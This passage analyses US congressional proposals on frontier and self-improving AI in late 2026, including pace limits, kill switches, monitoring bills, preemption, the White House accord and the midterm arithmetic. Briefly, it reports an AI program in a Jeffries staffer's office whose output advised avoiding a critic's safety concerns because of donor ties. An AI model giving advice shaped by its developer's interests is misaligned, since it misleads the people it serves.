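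Outsiders would find it hard to check any of this without the company's logs, which is a reason to combine a wait with evaluators inside the company. CAISI might be able to impose a wait under the SAFE draft by arguing that a model doing research is an input to development. A voluntary wait could start immediately, but Schiff's collective action problem would fully apply. In the invented example, a laboratory that waited 14 days would complete nearly five generations in 18 months, while a rival that waited 90 days would complete not quite three.

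### Anthropic's own bill

Anthropic had already been quietly showing lawmakers its own draft bill, according to an October 16 Politico report cited in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and submit to evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) also lists whistleblower protections. Neither account mentions a limit on pace, which Amodei proposed six weeks later.

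Anthropic's conditions for halting a model use the same figures as the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. But the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, so a model that helped someone build a nuclear weapon would apparently not qualify. The procedure would also be harder for the government, because the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order instead of issuing one itself. No other agency could suspend a model.

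*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), published in *Transformer*, argues that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Hashim has a point, since in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks without needing a judge. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, so it might have replaced existing protections with new ones that are difficult to use. Bullock was kinder, calling the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. An Anthropic spokesperson said the proposal would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments".

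Hashim also questions Anthropic's motives. He thinks the draft reads as if the company's business interests had won out over its safety concerns, and he fears that a weak law would use up Congress's willingness to pass a strong one. OpenAI invites a similar suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI published its blueprint for federal regulation in the same week in June that Altman met congressional leaders and the Great American AI Act appeared. The blueprint would write the substance of laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then preempt state regulation. A company that already complies with such rules would have to change little if they became the national limit.

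Trump has made almost the opposite complaint, asking in September when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors respond to the charge that the largest companies are writing rules to keep out competitors. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, that the bill covers only a handful of companies and not startups. That is true of its most expensive duties, but a company that grew past the billion-dollar threshold would have only 90 days to write a safety framework and hire an auditor. Its larger rivals would have done both long before.

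A limit on pace raises the question of self-interest more sharply, because Amodei's proposal could cost Anthropic its lead or help protect it, depending on which developers Congress chose to cover. A waiting period that applied only to the most capable model would hurt the leading company, because the others could catch up while it waited. One that applied to every developer would tend to preserve the gap between first and second place.

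## Why has no such bill become law?

No bill on superintelligence or self-improving AI has become law. Supporters of such bills agree more about the danger than about the remedy, and President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI companies. The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers, but too few seats to end debate in the Senate or override a veto without Republican help. Several committees also share jurisdiction over the bills, and some of their incoming chairs don't want a new panel to take over the subject.

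### Where the bills stand

None of the proposals seems to have reached a vote in either chamber. The table gives the latest public status of each. The FRONTIER Act's co-sponsors and the status of Ro Khanna's plan come from a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Proposal | Sponsors | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
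| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | In the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Whitesides, Harrigan | Sent to the House science committee in August |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Pending with 11 co-sponsors; Trahan has outlined a revision |
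| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | In committee in both chambers since September |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna | Still only planned in mid-November |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Discussion draft, early December |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Released in the week ending December 4 |
| Senate catastrophic-risk bill | Cruz, Klobuchar | Under negotiation; no public text |

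A separate proposal in Senator Mark Warner's July framework is also called the "SAFE AI Act". Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on their bill. There is no sign that they got one.

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the annual defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The dispute over AI in that bill is about chip exports. As of November 23, a proposed Senate amendment would ban sales of some of the most powerful chips to countries including China, while the House version had nothing comparable (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). No account of the negotiations seems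 to mention testing, licensing or shutting down frontier models.

Chip restrictions have advantages that the other bills lack. They mainly restrain a foreign rival, whereas a limit on the pace of AI development would restrain American laboratories. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one chip bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, by 42 votes to 2 in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scandal involving Nvidia strengthened the push for restrictions, and that both Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, support adding them to the final bill.

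### The Cruz-Klobuchar talks

In 2026, new safety rules were most likely to come from a Senate bill that the public has never seen. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, negotiated it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, that senators might introduce the bill the following week.

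The optimism lasted about a day. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, had aired her concerns on X, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the window for acting before the election was "essentially shut" by September 16. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

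The terms under discussion were fairly strong. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, developers would have had a "duty of care", a legal responsibility to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and send in government auditors. Reuters couldn't determine what would count as "reasonable".

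The bill probably would not have covered self-improvement. Cruz described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar spoke much more broadly of the greatest risks posed by AI models. Under Cruz's description, the bill would not have required a company to take care when its AI was designing its own successor.

Democrats may also have had a reason to wait. Cantwell is expected to chair the Commerce Committee from January, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026), and could then propose more than Democrats would have got in a September deal. Her own framework would require developers to report incidents including "unsafe recursive self-improvement". But she will still need Republican votes, and Cruz had been willing to negotiate. In November he still hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next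 Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

### The race with China

Johnson told CNN on September 13 that if Congress holds an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". The next day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Thune, Johnson's counterpart in the Senate, disagreed, telling reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats without harming the country's position in the race. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who testified in 2025, went further at the April 2026 roundtable. According to AP, he warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on key national security concerns.

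Johnson's argument is good against a pause that binds only American companies. It is much weaker against reporting and testing, which take a small share of a laboratory's time. It is weaker still as a defense of the administration's record, because the administration resists rules at home on the grounds that the country is in a race with China, yet it was willing to let Chinese buyers have American chips. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for them by May 11, according to licensing records that a Republican committee chairman released in November. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the main chip involved.

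The two debates are also connected because export controls that slow Chinese laboratories would let American ones go more slowly without falling behind. A member who votes for chip restrictions in December would therefore have a better answer to Johnson in January.

### The fear of hasty law

Johnson also urged members not to panic and to treat AI as they had treated earlier technologies. Many members of both parties have shared his caution. A bipartisan House task force reported in December 2024 that it was "unreasonable" to expect immediate action from Congress on AI, according to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. The task force preferred flexible rules for each sector.

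The bills themselves provide some support for this. The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have covered the breach its sponsors cite, and the Sanders-Casar pause might stop a company from fixing a dangerous flaw. Careful committee work could catch such errors.

The think tank Institute for Progress finds in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* that the evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated research, but that the resulting speedup and its dangers are less well understood. It still recommends some preparation now, partly because a frightened public might later demand poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centers.

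Congress has had time to prepare. Chuck Schumer held his nine forums three years ago, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has been in committee for 14 months. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) blames some of the delay on the forums' secrecy, arguing that the press and public learned too little to see why a law was needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations. Both explanations could be true, but open hearings since then haven't produced a law either.

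### State laws

Congress has not agreed on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. At a House hearing in January 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended a Trump order that seeks to block state AI rules. He argued that a "tremendous patchwork" of state laws favors the largest companies because they can best afford to comply (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026).

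His point about cost is fair for small firms, but frontier rules apply to only a few very rich companies. It also supports having a single standard but doesn't show that the standard should be weak. The Cruz-Klobuchar measure would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as AI that helps design nuclear or biological weapons, in exchange for a federal duty of care. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let stronger state laws stand. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on.

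In return for federal rules, Republicans would probably most want preemption of state laws, and the election made that harder for Democrats to concede. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. The stronger their state laws become, the more they would lose in a weak federal bargain. But companies facing more state laws may press Republicans to accept a tougher federal law.

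### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's alternative to legislation is the White House Accord of September 29. According to AP, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, and the text leaves room for later regulation. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

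The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by December 31, three days before the new Congress convenes. If every company meets the deadline, Trump can claim to have obtained in three months what the SAFE draft wouldn't require until 18 months after it became law. This is the strongest argument for voluntary measures, and it is a serious one if automated research may arrive in 2027.

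No law penalizes a company that misses the deadline, though, or one that hires an auditor and shows it very little. In September, Blumenthal cited reports that OpenAI had restricted its independent auditors. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits to be mandatory for all frontier developers, says oversight is also becoming harder as the models improve. Auditors who already work inside the companies would make a later mandate easier to enforce, but the accord may also make that mandate less likely by giving hesitant members of Congress a reason to wait.

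### Campaign money

The AI industry's largest political fund, the super PAC Leading the Future, has $100 million. In the summer it spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for the House. Both figures come from The Lever's review of campaign records, which Truthout republished as *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*. The fund's major donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who told the first Senate hearing on AI, in 2016, that it was time to start thinking about the dangers.

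The Lever also found that allies of AI companies had given unusually large support to the five members of the House Democrats' AI commission. Technology investor Ron Conway and his wife gave $58,000 to Zoe Lofgren's campaign and fundraising committee. Lofgren is in line to chair the House science committee, where the bill on monitoring self-improving AI is pending.

The contributions are not evidence that anyone changed position. Ted Lieu, another of the five, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act. Josh Gottheimer, whom Leading the Future endorsed, has proposed a bill to set security standards for AI agents. The industry also did not keep every critic out of Congress. California voters elected Scott Wiener, who had written several of the state's AI laws. The money may matter more as a warning to members with no strong view on AI, who can see how Bores's law hurt him and avoid the same risk by doing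 nothing.

After the election, over 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to give important committee chairs only to members who refuse money from technology super PACs, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries*. They also wanted chairs who would reject voluntary pledges and preemption.

Anthropic's donations to Democrats have created a more awkward problem. A Jeffries staff member built an AI program, largely with Anthropic's model, that tracked lawmakers' posts and drafted advice. According to *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026), after Coxon resigned, the program's output recommended hearings "rather than a bill" and suggested that Jeffries avoid repeating Coxon's concerns because of the donations. Jeffries's office said he did not know about the program and never used its material.

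### Extinction and present harms

Some experts think talk of extinction distracts Congress from the harm AI is already doing. Nicol Turner Lee made roughly this argument to the House in 2025. In September 2026, Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, held a hearing on surveillance and monopoly. One witness was a mother whose son died after following "so-called safety guidance" from ChatGPT, according to News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*.

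Jayapal cited the warnings about extinction as another reason to restrain the same companies, and her planned National AI Charter Act addresses both subjects. It would put union and public-interest representatives on the boards of AI companies and let federal inspectors trigger emergency shutdowns, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their charters, so a laboratory's future could depend on Congress, which has so far been unable to pass such a bill.

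Judging by votes, bills about AI's present harms have done better in Congress than bills about the risk of extinction. In March 2026 a House committee passed a bill requiring chatbot companies to disclose certain information to children. In April, Cruz joined Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, on a bill to let parents see their children's chat logs, as CNA's *US lawmakers take on AI chatbots, fraud in new bills* reported. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers. Dozens of senators in both parties will therefore vote for a measure related to AI when their constituents can see the problem on their electricity bills.

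Negotiations with Trump could crowd out measures on self-improving AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, whose topics include children, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and education. Trump might sign a bill that covered only these topics, but it would do nothing about self-improving AI.

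### The midterm results

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and Republicans won 173, with three undecided in Lau and colleagues' December 1 count. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, including the independents who sit with them, and Republicans will have 44.

In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so it didn't separate voters angry about noise and electricity bills from those who feared losing control of AI. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, which suggests that many had these in mind. An AP-NORC poll in September is better evidence about AI itself. In it, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", although they could have been thinking of jobs or chatbots as easily as superintelligence.

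The new majorities fall short at each later stage of passing a law over opposition.

| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 259 | 31 |

Four Republican senators could plausibly be found. Hawley co-wrote a testing bill, Jim Banks wants oversight of unreleased models, and Cruz and Thune took part in the talks. But no existing bill has the support of all four, and Cruz wants preemption, which many Democrats reject. The table also counts every Democrat as a yes vote. Each Democrat who opposes a bill as too weak or too strong raises the number of Republicans needed by one, and Bernie Sanders wants a ban while others want little more than incident reports.

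A veto would be much harder to overcome. Even if all 19 House Republicans who signed the May letter on frontier models returned to Congress and voted to override, the House would still be 12 votes short. Trump might still sign a bill. Reuters only inferred his refusal from his remark that existing law already gave the government adequate tools, and he signed an accord that leaves room for regulation. But members have little reason to take a difficult vote on a bill they expect him to reject.

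The annual defense bill offers a way around a presidential veto. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later. Suppose Democrats attached a limit on the pace of AI development to the next defense bill, and it passed in December 2027. With the SAFE draft's 18-month delay, the rules would take effect in June 2029, after Trump leaves office and about two years after some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher.

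Democrats won't need Republican votes to investigate. From January, many House committee chairs will be able to subpoena the data on automated research that companies now publish selectively, such as the breakdown of tasks behind Anthropic's index. When a user on X suggested televised trials of technology executives, Senator Ed Markey replied that Democrats would need to "plant new forests" for the subpoenas. Without a new law, subpoenas could give Congress much of the evidence that the Whitesides-Harrigan bill is meant to collect, but they can't slow a company down.

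### Who should lead?

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". The current bills are spread across committees, with the testing bill in Commerce, the kill switch bill in Homeland Security and the monitoring bill in the science committee. Obernolte and Trahan's original draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

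Three proposals would bring the work together. Lieu and Bill Foster discussed a House select committee with Jeffries in September, and Jeffries had not ruled it out by October. In November John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a Senate select committee, writing that the party had a "two-year audition" before the presidential election. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, then challenging Schumer for the Senate leadership, replied that he wanted a joint House-Senate committee. Under his plan, standing committees would continue with bills that are nearly ready, and the joint committee would work on subjects that cross their boundaries.

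The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also wants a joint committee, specifically because of automated research. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), it calls the potential threat significant and time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively.

A joint select committee could hold hearings for both chambers and write one bill, so the House and Senate would not have to reconcile separate versions. Its members could settle commerce, security and liability questions together, which no standing committee has the authority to do. Congress could also guarantee a vote on the committee's proposal. It did this in 2011, when a law creating a joint committee on the deficit required both chambers to vote on its plan without amendments, and by simple majority even in the Senate. A similar guarantee for AI would remove the need for four Republican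 votes on the final bill, but Democrats would need those votes, and possibly Trump's signature, to create the guarantee. The 2011 committee also failed to agree on a plan.

A select committee could take some control over AI bills from the incoming chairs, and Semafor reported in November that some of them were lobbying against one. Lofgren has already named AI as one of three legislative priorities for her committee, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Ron Wyden, who will lead the Senate Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics first, and Sanders did not endorse the idea. Cruz, who is about to lose his chair, said taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense".

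They also object that a new panel needs staff, rooms and rules, and could delay bills that committees have already studied. The 2023 forums and the 2024 House task force both cut across committees, and both ended in reports, partly because neither could send a bill to the floor. A more encouraging precedent is the House select committee of 2002, which collected proposals from the standing committees and assembled the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security. President George W. Bush signed it about five months after the House set up the committee, but he had asked for the department himself.

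A select committee with the same power to assemble a bill would be most useful for legislation on self-improving AI, because the science committee can require measurements but cannot by itself write liability rules or decide who may order a shutdown. The standing committees may well be faster for narrower measures such as incident reporting.

George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran have started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members from both parties. It has no power to hold official hearings or send bills to the floor, but its members plan to help write legislation and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

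On December 1, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer over Van Hollen, the joint committee's main advocate in the contest. Schumer has not taken a position on the joint committee, though his spokeswoman had said he was working on an AI agenda with the incoming heads of the standing committees. The House can create a select committee without the Senate. The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) explains that such decisions take formal effect in the rules package that the House adopts by simple majority when it convenes in January.
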